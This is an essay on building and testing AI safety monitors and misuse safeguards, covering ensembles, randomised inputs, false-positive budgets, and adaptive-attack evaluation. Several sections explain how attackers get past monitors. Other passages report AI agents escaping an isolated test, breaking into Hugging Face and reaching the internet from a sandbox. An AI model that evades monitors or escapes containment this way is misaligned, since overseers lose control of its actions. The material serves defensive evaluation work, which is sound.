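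Random typing errors do much less against a request in ordinary language, because people and models can usually still understand it. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character-level changes as only moderately effective against such attacks, and says they reduce normal performance too much for the robustness they add. Its method, *SemanticSmooth*, instead uses transformations that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. A monitor could likewise judge several paraphrases of an answer, though this will probably work no better against indirect wording than judging a single paraphrase.

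### Varying the question about an image

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question instead of the image. A language model paraphrases a question about an image in five ways and splits each paraphrase into three simpler questions. A vision-language model answers all fifteen, and PDA combines the answers. This is meant to keep a perturbation designed to spoil one answer from spoiling the others.

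Here are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, on a standard set of questions about photographs. The attacker had white-box access and could change each colour value by up to 2.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% |
| SmoothLLM, changing a run of characters | 86.4% | 45.4% |
| SemanticSmooth, paraphrasing | 85.0% | 45.2% |
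| FARE, a form of adversarial training | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% |

SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth barely helped, although they also vary the question. Asking the same question repeatedly and taking a vote raised accuracy under attack only to 49%. Since simple paraphrasing did so little, splitting the question into parts probably contributes a good deal.

Xu, Luo and Liu then tried adaptive attacks that averaged over the random paraphrases, the random ways of splitting the question, or both. PDA's accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%, compared with 40% to 42% without a defence. On a second test, where the model had to identify objects in synthetic pictures, PDA's accuracy fell from 57% to between 53% and 55%.

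These results are encouraging, but the attacks may have been weak. Averaging over both random steps should produce the strongest attack, since it matches the defence most closely, yet on the photograph questions it did worse than averaging over either step alone. The undefended model also got 39% of those questions right when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8, which is a high score under a white-box attack of that size.

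PDA also improves accuracy when there is no attack, from 62.5% to 75.8% on the synthetic pictures. This makes some of the other results hard to interpret. Xu, Luo and Liu tested commercial models, including GPT-5, on images made to fool LLaVA, and PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy on the photograph questions from 81% to 90%. They don't report GPT-5's accuracy on unattacked images, so the gain may have had little to do with the attack.

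PDA was tested on question answering, not safety monitoring, but it would be easy to try on a monitor. The operator writes the questions the monitor answers about an image, so attackers can't manipulate them directly. For the cleaning products, the questions could cover what each bottle contains, whether the two are dangerous together, and whether the chat model's answer tells the user how to combine them. PDA also keeps the whole image, so the monitor doesn't lose information as it would with heavy noise or random omission. The main drawback is speed. In one test, the full version took 15.5 seconds per picture, compared with 5.5 seconds for a simpler version and 4.5 seconds without PDA.

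### When noise discourages attackers

The random step described so far disrupts attacks that people have already made. It might also discourage them from attacking at all. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study people who can pay to improve how they look to a classifier, such as students who take extra lessons for an admissions test. In their model, people change their features only if the increase in their chance of acceptance is worth more than the cost.

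A similar calculation can be done for a monitor, using invented numbers. Suppose disguising a dangerous request is worthwhile to a user if it raises the chance of getting an answer by more than 60 percentage points. A monitor flags every undisguised dangerous request and 1% of requests that look innocent. Disguise raises the chance of getting through from 0% to 99%, so every attacker uses it, and the monitor catches 1% of them.

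Now suppose the monitor lets 39% of undisguised dangerous requests through at random. Disguise then raises the chance of success by only 60 percentage points, which is no more than attackers lose by using it, so they stop. The monitor catches 61% of the dangerous requests, and its false-positive rate doesn't change.

No provider would accept this for biological weapons, and it works only if a user can't try again. It also requires the provider to keep its word. Once attackers stop disguising their requests, the provider could catch all of them by flagging everything that looks dangerous, but attackers who expect this will go back to disguising them. Braverman and Garg prove that this problem arises whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule.

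They suggest making the features themselves noisier, because a decision-maker can commit more easily to receiving less information than to ignoring information it has. In one of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate with noisy features than any fixed rule is with exact ones. This is the best theoretical argument for giving a monitor a noisy input. It is compatible with the earlier result that an ideal judge never gains from reading less, because that result takes the attackers' strategy as given, whereas here the noise changes what attackers do.

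The model is very simple. It has only one feature, and the people in it know exactly how much effort each change will take. Braverman and Garg show that noise can help, but not that it usually does. Too much noise would make the monitor's judgements little better than chance, and noise doesn't deter an attacker for whom disguise is easy.

### Whether anyone has tested random compression

In 2023, Greenblatt was optimistic about randomising how a monitor's images are compressed, but knew of no tests. Researchers had already tested much of the idea on ordinary image classifiers. One such defence, BaRT, uses 25 kinds of random transformation, and Gao and colleagues report that it took three years to break. Their results suggest that random compression would give little lasting protection against an attacker who knows the monitor's internals and the possible compression methods.

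Greenblatt had a weaker attacker in mind, one who can't inspect the system and risks a ban with every suspicious attempt. Gao and colleagues agree that randomness makes attacks harder in roughly this situation, but they didn't measure by how much for a monitor. The closest recent evidence comes from Xu, Luo and Liu, who also tried altering images at random before LLaVA answered questions about them. This raised accuracy under attack from 45% to 70%, only 2 points more than fixed JPEG compression achieved. Combining random alteration with PDA raised it to 80%. They report no attack designed to get around the random alterations, so the 70% may be too high.

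None of these studies tested a safety monitor with random compression against attackers who knew about the compression and could make only a few queries. Greenblatt's proposal therefore remains largely untested, and the results from image classifiers are a reason to expect less from it than he did. A provider that tries it should keep changing the set of compression methods.

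## Combining monitors that see different things

A provider can combine restrictions by running several monitors that each read different information, so that an attacker has to fool all of them at once.

### Redwood Research's plan

Greenblatt's reply to O'Gara also appeared as a separate post, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. It describes how a company could offer a powerful model for biology questions even if attackers can fool each of its individual models. The company would remove biology data from its main model's training and offer a second model that knows biology. Users of the second model would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price.

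Several monitors would check each exchange with the second model. One might read only the user's request and another only the answer, while others might read a paraphrase or a copy with random parts missing. They could also use different underlying models and training data. To save money, the company could run a random selection of them on each exchange.

Biology experts would then review the exchanges the monitors rated most suspicious. They would ban anyone they caught seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and refer suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

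The plan relies on attackers needing a lot of help. Redwood Research assumes that building a biological weapon would take at least hundreds of queries, and uses 100 in its example. If each query has a probability *c* of exposing the attacker, independently of the others, the chance of catching them within *n* queries is:

1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

Suppose the experts can review 0.1% of harmless queries, and at that false-positive rate the monitors catch only 5% of a competent attacker's queries. The chance of catching the attacker within 100 queries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

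| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of catching them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The plan would work much less well if a few very good answers were enough. Redwood Research doubts that 1 to 30 answers would help much, but accepts that people may disagree on this point.

Slow reviews also reduce the protection. If an attacker can send 40 more queries before anyone reads the flagged one, only flags on the first 60 help, and the chance of catching the attacker in time falls to 95%. Redwood Research suggests pausing accounts that have many queries waiting for review.

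Even 99.4% might not be enough if many people tried. With 200 attackers, the chance that at least one would finish is about 70%. To address this, Redwood Research proposes that the company would have to shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models.

### When one trick works every time

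The 99.4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that each query is an independent chance to catch the attacker. An attacker who finds a way past the monitors can reuse it, and if it always works, the monitors will never catch them, however many queries they send.

An average catch rate of 5% can therefore mean very different things.

| How the monitors reach 5% | Attackers caught within 100 queries |
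|---|---|
| They flag 5% of every attacker's queries at random | 99.4% |
| They flag 10% of queries from half the attackers and none from the rest | 50% |
| They flag every query from 5% of attackers and none from the rest | 5% |

A test that scored single queries from many attackers would give the same result in all three cases. Redwood Research proposes a better test, in which biology and AI experts try to complete about 50 varied queries without a very high chance of getting caught. The experts know the general design and can practise on a copy built from open models.

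Giving the monitors different inputs makes it less likely that one trick will fool them all, but attackers can combine tricks. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers did this against Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, splitting up the request to fool one monitor and disguising the answer to fool the other.

### Retries and bans

Randomness can help an attacker who gets unlimited tries. Suppose a monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt. With ten tries and no penalty for being caught, the attacker has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. If the first catch ends the attacker's access, the first try has to succeed, so the chance falls to 10%.

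| Provider's response | Chance of at least one answer | Chance of at least three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Allows ten tries without penalty | 65% | 7% |
| Bans the user after the third catch | 27% | 0.9% |
| Bans the user after the first catch | 10% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that a banned user can't return. In Redwood Research's example, 100 queries would produce about five flags, so an attacker who could open a new account after each ban would need only about six accounts. The passport check is therefore important to the plan.

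Automatic bans would also remove many innocent users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag and an 8% chance of three or more, if the errors are independent. A virologist would probably be flagged more often, because much of their ordinary work resembles what the monitors are meant to detect. Human reviewers can clear these people first, which makes strict bans possible.

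The provider also has to decide whether to answer a suspicious query before it has been reviewed. Redwood Research suggests that a company might review the most suspicious 0.2% of queries but refuse the most suspicious 2% or send them to a weaker model. This prevents more harm immediately, but an attacker learns something from each refusal about what the monitors catch, and most of the refused queries would never reach a reviewer who could ban the sender.

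For cybercrime, Redwood Research would accept looser controls. It expects AI to increase hacking mainly by making labour cheaper, so serious damage would take many more queries, perhaps 100,000 for $100 million of damage. Cheap monitors would check everything, and more expensive ones would check a random sample plus anything suspicious. People might review only 0.01% of queries. But these monitors would have to run on the company's main service, where passport checks may be impractical, which would make bans weaker. The company could respond by estimating the total damage and requiring identification if the estimate became too high.

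### Sharing a false-positive budget

Each additional monitor can raise its own false alarms. If five monitors each flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges and any one of them can trigger a review, the combined false-positive rate is between 0.1%, if they all flag the same exchanges, and 0.5%, if no two flag the same one. That is 1,000 to 5,000 reviews per million harmless exchanges.

The operator would have to set each monitor to flag only 0.02% of harmless exchanges to be sure of keeping the total false-positive rate within 0.1%. Each monitor would then miss more of the dangerous exchanges. This is why Karne's pairs of monitors stopped beating the best single monitor once he held the total false-positive rate fixed.

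Requiring a majority of monitors to flag an exchange avoids much of this problem. If five monitors with independent errors each flagged nearly 5% of harmless exchanges, a majority would flag only 0.1%. The operator can also add up the monitors' scores, giving better monitors more weight, and flag exchanges whose total exceeds a threshold. This uses more information than a vote because a score far above a monitor's threshold counts for more than one just above it.

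An invented example shows how these rules compare under attack. Five monitors produce normally distributed scores with independent errors, and dangerous exchanges score on average three standard deviations higher than harmless ones. Each rule has a combined false-positive rate of 0.1%. A monitor fooled by an attacker scores the dangerous exchange as if it were harmless.

| Rule | Catch rate, no monitor fooled | Two fooled | Four fooled |
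|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor can flag | 83% | 65% | 30% |
| Three of the five must flag | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Average score, equal weights | Over 99.9% | 83% | 4% |

A single monitor would catch 46% here if nobody fooled it. Averaging the monitors' scores is clearly best without an attack and still best when two of the five monitors fail. When only one still works, the other four outvote it under a majority rule and dilute its score in an average, so it works much better to flag whenever any monitor does.

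Averaging also has a weakness the table doesn't show, because an attacker may be able to make a monitor unusually confident that an exchange is safe. If the two fooled monitors scored dangerous exchanges three standard deviations below the average for harmless ones, the average-score rule would catch only 4% of the dangerous exchanges, while the any-monitor rule would still catch 65%. The operator could prevent this by limiting how far one monitor can lower the average.

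These differences matter for restricted monitors because designers often add one so that it will disagree with the others. An output-only classifier is most useful when a persuasive prompt has fooled every monitor that read it, but a majority vote would then overrule the classifier. A reasonable compromise is to average the scores but also let the restricted monitor flag an exchange on its own at a very strict threshold. Incer and colleagues similarly let their restricted malware detector flag a program on its own.

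### Whether monitors make different mistakes

The example assumed independent errors, but real monitors often find the same cases difficult. If two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of dangerous exchanges, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. If each monitor misses 10%, both miss 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed.

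Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of three monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. Two were text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, and the third was a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the chat model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe therefore relies on the chat model's own processing of the exchange, while the classifiers process the text separately.

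About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe alone, nearly as few as against the larger classifier. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked substantially better than either alone, and better than the two text classifiers together. The probe's ranking of the attacks also correlated less with the larger classifier's ranking than the smaller classifier's did. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe's different errors probably come from its access to the chat model's activations or from its much simpler design.

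The probe also needs far less computation than a separate classifier. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

Each combination was scored on the same exchanges used to choose its weights, which would normally make the result look too good. Equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe with the larger classifier, so this probably made little difference. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were made before the comparison, so none were designed to beat the combination. The later test of Anthropic's final system is better evidence, because people were trying to beat the combination.

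A classifier may make many of the same errors on different versions of an input, which could be one reason attackers got past the feature-squeezing detector that Xu, Evans and Qi built.

A monitor can also make the same errors as the model it watches. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test in which the UK's AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to monitor another, GPT-6 Astra, acting as an agent. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it read the agent's actions and 51% when it also read the agent's full reasoning. The institute warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

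OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and the institute believes this made its evaluations less effective. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. Without false-positive rates, it's unclear whether the drop partly reflects the monitor flagging less overall.

An operator could run both versions of that monitor and act on a flag from either. Together they would miss between 0% and 19% of violations, depending on how much their misses overlapped. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 9.7%, but it would probably be closer to 19% because the same model makes both judgements. Using another developer's model for one version might reduce the overlap, but the operator would have to be willing to share its agents' records with that developer.

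### Monitors in sequence

Many deployed systems use a monitor that needs little compute to select which exchanges a more compute-intensive one will read. If both monitors have to flag an exchange and each catches 95% of dangerous ones, the sequence catches 95% when they miss the same cases but about 90% when their errors are independent. A first monitor that misses cases the second would catch can therefore make the sequence worse, even though it would be valuable in a set where a flag from any one monitor is enough.

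The usual remedy is to set the first monitor's threshold very low. In Anthropic's final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The system refuses only 0.05% of traffic. The classifier can't correct the probe on the other 94.5% because it never receives those exchanges.

Google DeepMind uses a similar sequence to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). The probes read only the user's input. Existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested.

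### Two ways to divide the inputs of an agent's monitors

Claude Code's auto mode uses two monitors that see almost completely different material. The first screens tool results for planted instructions, and the second judges the agent's actions without seeing those results. To succeed, a planted instruction has to get past the first monitor, redirect the agent, and produce an action that the second monitor approves.

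OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach when it monitors its own agents for deception and unauthorised actions. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers, which NDTV Profit summarises in detail. Each layer reads more than the one before.

| Layer | What it reads | Which cases it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The agent's internal activity | Most traffic |
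| 1. Reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Cases the probes flag, and a random 5% of the rest |
| 2. Investigating agent | Available records from the agent's whole history, plus any code it runs to check them | Cases the reviewing model flags |
| 3. Further investigation | The same records compared with network logs, system data and past incidents | Cases from sensitive work, including training and evaluations |

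The most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

OpenAI's random 5% sample partly makes up for what the probes miss. An attacker can't influence which cases OpenAI samples, so the independence that Redwood Research's calculation requires is easy to achieve here. If an agent's misconduct involved 100 separately sampled pieces of activity and the probes missed them all, the reviewing model would have a 99.4% chance of receiving at least one. The model would still have to recognise the misconduct from that piece and the recent conversation.

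According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the reviewing model receives the same context that the agent had when it acted. This should help it with facts that auto mode's monitor can't see, such as who owns a job on a cluster. But it also exposes the reviewer to any persuasive explanation from the agent and any instruction in a web page the agent read.

The network logs in the last layer are a different kind of evidence because the agent doesn't write them as part of its account. They can show that an agent went online when it claims it didn't. But an agent with administrator access might be able to alter some logs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained that level of access to one of the company's own research clusters, after escaping an isolated security test and breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face.

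The two designs also serve different purposes. Auto mode has to approve or block an action before it runs, usually during a programming session while someone waits. OpenAI's system mostly reviews work afterwards and alerts people, so it has time to investigate. It also looks for deception, and the only evidence of that may be in an agent's reasoning. OpenAI tries to keep this evidence useful by not lowering an agent's training reward when a monitor flags the agent, since agents might otherwise learn to hide their misconduct.

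OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it strengthened the system. A live case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the monitors detected that an agent was reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

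OpenAI hasn't published catch rates for the system. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a version from before the improvements and found several gaps in what it reviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

False alarms limit how OpenAI can use the alerts. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can notify someone at any hour. For most other work, it alerts people only during working hours, and for internal use of Codex it has turned these alerts off. OpenAI is working on a rule that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

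The version for outside customers doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, although it can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's security team. NDTV Profit attributes the differences from the internal system to privacy requirements and technical limitations. Redwood Research's plan would be hard to apply here because it needs people who can review suspicious cases and ban the users responsible.

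The reviewing model is probably the weakest point in OpenAI's sequence. If an agent's reasoning leads this model to clear a case wrongly, the case never reaches the investigators, who could check the reasoning against the logs. The UK test suggests that such errors could happen often. The random 5% sample doesn't help because OpenAI draws it one layer earlier. OpenAI could add a second reviewer that reads only actions, preferably from a different model family, and investigate any case that either reviewer flags. It could also send investigators a random sample of the cases that both reviewers clear.

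## Testing whether a restricted monitor is safer

A restricted monitor will usually do well against attacks designed for the monitor it replaced, because many of those attacks rely on an input it no longer reads. The designer has to test both monitors against attackers who know which one they face to learn whether the restriction makes a service safer.

Before testing, the designer should write down what attackers want, what they know and what they can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this a threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and argue that nobody can properly check a claim of robustness without one. For the chat service, an attacker might want instructions for a weapon, know that the monitor ignores images, and be able to send 100 requests before being banned.

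Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that attackers know how the defence works. A designer can keep a detail secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by sending queries. A random choice of what to omit, made anew for each input, meets both conditions. Attackers can often work out a fixed compression method by sending queries, as Sitawarin and colleagues found, so testers should know the method from the start.

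### Setting thresholds and measuring clean accuracy

The first step is to set each version's threshold so that all versions have the same false-positive rate on real traffic. Measuring a low rate takes a lot of traffic. At a target of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges should produce about 10 false alarms, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. With 100 false alarms in 100,000 exchanges, the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

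The designer should choose the threshold on one sample and check it on another. Someone also has to read the flagged exchanges, because a few will really be dangerous. For a randomised monitor, the false alarm count has to include harmless cases that the operator flags because the vote was too close.

Next, the designer removes each input channel in turn and measures what share of ordinary misuse the monitor still catches. Every version has to run on the same underlying model, which was not the case in Fang and colleagues' test without images.

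Each version then needs retraining, or new instructions, to suit its new input. A monitor told to check a photograph it no longer receives might flag every message that mentions one. Retraining changes the scores, so the designer has to reset the threshold and measure the catch rate again. If the catch rate recovers, much of the original loss came from poor adaptation rather than missing information. The full-view version should get equal tuning, or the comparison will unfairly favor the restricted one.

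### Attacking every version with equal effort

Ordinary test cases are poor evidence of what a determined attacker can find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

Testing with existing attacks isn't enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences for machine-learning classifiers. Nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence and found that most added no robustness. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

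Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Breaking one or two parts of a complicated defence was often enough to defeat it. No single method worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to fit adaptive attacks to each defence by hand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for language models. Its adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

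To compare versions of a monitor fairly, the designer should give each one attackers of similar skill, with the same number of hours and queries and the same computing power. If the same people attack two versions in turn, half should start with each version, because what they learn on the first will help them with the second.

Some attacks on a restricted monitor work by hiding the dangerous meaning in the part of the input it no longer reads. A set of attacks written for the full-view monitor will include few of these, because the attackers had less reason to try them. The tests should also include the chat model, and should count an attack as a success only if the model's answer would still help the attacker.

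Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results of all the attacks for each test case, so that a case counts as caught only if the monitor catches it under every attack. Suppose two attacks each get 30 of 100 dangerous requests past a monitor. The average catch rate is 70%, but if the attacks succeed on different requests, an attacker who can try both will get 60 requests through, and the catch rate is 40%. Where a provider bans users, the designer should also report how the catch rate changes with the number of tries.

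### Reporting intervals

A catch rate from a small test can be far from the true rate. If a monitor catches a share p of n dangerous cases, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a system for detecting changes in a safety classifier's inputs succeeded in 17 of 20 tests with real jailbreaks. That is 85%, but the interval runs from 64% to 95%.

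The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If 400 attacks use only ten tricks between them, the designer may learn little more from them than from ten attacks. The small red-team counts for Anthropic's classifiers have the same problem. Reporting how many successes came from each trick and each attacker lets readers see this.

### How old attacks can pick the wrong version

Here are invented results for three versions of the chat service's monitor. All three have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each catch rate comes from 400 independent cases. The brackets give 95% intervals.

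| Version | Ordinary misuse | Attacks designed for the full view | Attacks designed for this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 92% (89–94%) | 40% (35–45%) | 40% (35–45%) |
| No images | 80% (76–84%) | 78% (74–82%) | 25% (21–29%) |
| Random omission | 85% (81–88%) | 70% (65–74%) | 52% (47–57%) |

The monitor without image input catches the old attacks at nearly the same rate as ordinary misuse, because most of those attacks relied on altered images. Attackers who know about the restriction put the dangerous part of the request in the image, and the catch rate falls to 25%.

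If half of all dangerous cases come from skilled attackers, the overall catch rates are:

| Version | Estimate from old attacks | Estimate from attacks designed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| Full view | 66% | 66% |
| No images | 79% | 52.5% |
| Random omission | 77.5% | 68.5% |

A designer who tested only with the old attacks would drop the images, which is the worst of the three choices here. The monitor without images does worse than the full-view monitor on both ordinary misuse and attacks designed for it, so it would be the worse choice whatever the share of skilled attackers.

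Random omission is the best choice only if skilled attackers account for more than about 37% of dangerous cases. Below that, it loses more on ordinary misuse than it gains against attackers. Its advantage over the full view against designed attacks is 12 points (95% interval about 5 to 19). With only 20 cases per version, the designer might have found that one version caught 8 and the other 10. The intervals would have been 22–61% and 30–70%, too wide to show which version was better.

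### Signs of false robustness

The numbers in the last column are more reliable when the attacks used to produce them are stronger. An attack may fail because no input would have fooled the monitor, or because the attacker's search missed one that would.

A search for attacks that follows the slope of the classifier's error can fail if the defence obstructs it, as fixed compression did until attackers adapted to it in 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that year and found that seven relied on this kind of obstruction. Testers should therefore also try attacks that don't use the slope. If these succeed where slope-based attacks fail, the slope is probably misleading.

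Randomness can also obstruct an attacker's search, but as with other random preprocessing, the protection may disappear against a better attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working properly. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and measure how much the success rate falls. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of search steps. If that raises the success rate, the original search stopped too early.

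Another warning sign is that an attack doesn't succeed more often when the tester allows larger changes. Suppose an attack gets 45% of requests past a monitor when it can change each colour value by up to 8, but only 38% when the limit is 16. The larger limit permits every change the smaller one did, so the attack's search must have got worse.

Carlini and colleagues expect an attack with no limit on how much it changes the input to succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the input with one from another class. This is less clear when a monitor reads several channels and the attacker can't change all of them. For example, the image attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision never got more than 27% of harmful answers through. The attacker could change the image but not the harmful answer, so perhaps no image would have done better. A tester could check by trying thousands of ordinary photographs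 in place of the attack image. If any photograph works where the attack failed, the attack's search was too weak to find an image that works.

A test result is also suspect if a transferred attack, one made for a different model, beats an attack made directly on the monitor. An attacker with full access could also have used the transferred attack, so the direct attack should do at least as well. In a test of a restricted monitor, the full-view version is an obvious source of transferred attacks. If any row of the invented table had a higher catch rate in the last column than in the middle one, the designer would know that the attacks designed for that version were too weak.

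Testers can also test the attack itself. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) slightly modify a classifier so that every test input has an adversarial example, which a sound attack must then find. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Similarly, a developer could give its testers a copy of the monitor with a deliberate blind spot and check whether they find the blind spot.

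Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a monitor is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started treating five common signs of an obstructed search as a complete test, although some obstructed searches show none of them. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy everything on their own checklist.

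### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed an image classifier that combines lower-resolution images, randomness and an ensemble. It receives each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4. Before the classifier reads these copies, the system adds noise, shifts them by up to 3 pixels, and slightly varies their contrast and colour.

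A neural network processes a picture in a series of layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes the whole network mistake a dog for a car, the middle layers often still identify a dog. They therefore take a separate prediction from each of several layers. They adjust the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then use a high score for each class, but not the highest. This makes the result less vulnerable to a single overconfident layer than a simple average would be.

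The classifier's reported accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in 10 classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8. The classifier had no adversarial training, and its CIFAR-100 result was about 5 points better than the best existing method. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked to people like the wrong class, which seemed to be further evidence that it classified pictures much as people do.

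*Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, challenged these claims in November 2024. The classifier showed several signs of false robustness. In one comparison, a direct attack left 54.0% of pictures correctly classified, while a transferred attack left 32.6%. The attack used in the original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases in a test where adversarial examples were guaranteed to exist. The four researchers reported that an adaptive attack reduced accuracy to near zero.

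But their attack had a bug. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change a colour value by up to 8. The code measured this limit from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the changes added up to about 16 after two rounds and 24 after three. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, shows one picture with changes of 83, about ten times the limit, and calculates that they could have reached 160.

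Fort discovered the problem in December 2024, when he tried to reproduce the attacks with his own code and got different results. The researchers quickly acknowledged the mistake and published corrected results in February 2025. With the changes kept within the limit, the attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 62% starting accuracy is lower than the 72% originally claimed, probably because the researchers attacked a simpler demonstration version.

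Fort reports that a stronger version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when he attacked it within the limit. He calls this figure preliminary, and a better attack could lower it. It is already less than half of the original 48%, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much robustness remains.

Carlini and Tramèr had co-written *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, so even experts in this kind of testing can get it wrong. A simple safeguard is to have a separate script compare each finished attack with the original input and reject any that break the rules. The script should not share code with the attack, or it may repeat the same error.

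Fort also questions whether every attack within the limit should count as a success. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the classifier that the altered house was a road and the altered sea was a mountain. Two pictures are very little evidence, but people testing a monitor have a similar problem. If rewording a dangerous request makes it harmless, the monitor is right to let it through, so testers have to check that each successful attack is still dangerous.

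### What to ask a developer to disclose

The UK's AI Security Institute offers developers a template for assessing safeguards against misuse. It accompanies UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which describes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. For a restricted monitor, a reviewer should ask more specific questions:

- What does the monitor read in each channel, after any compression or random omission, and who can influence it?
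- What is the false-positive rate, on what traffic, and from how many harmless exchanges?
- How does the catch rate for each kind of harm change when the developer removes each channel, using the same model and retraining each version?
- What did the attackers know about the restriction, and how many people, hours and queries did the developer spend on each version?
- How many attacks hid their meaning in the removed channel, and how many of those succeeded?
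- Did any transferred attack do better than the attacks designed for the version under test?
- How many cases lie behind each percentage, and how many distinct methods and attackers produced them?
- Has the developer changed the monitor, its threshold or the chat model since the tests?

A good answer to one question can't make up for a missing answer to another. For example, Anthropic reported a lower miss rate after giving auto mode's monitor more context, but that result is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

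Carlini and colleagues want developers to release their code and trained models so that others can repeat the tests. A company may reasonably decide not to publish its monitor or the attacks that beat it, since attackers could use both. It can still share them confidentially with an outside reviewer, along with the failed attacks and the attack code. Fort found the bug in the attack on his classifier by reading the other researchers' private code.
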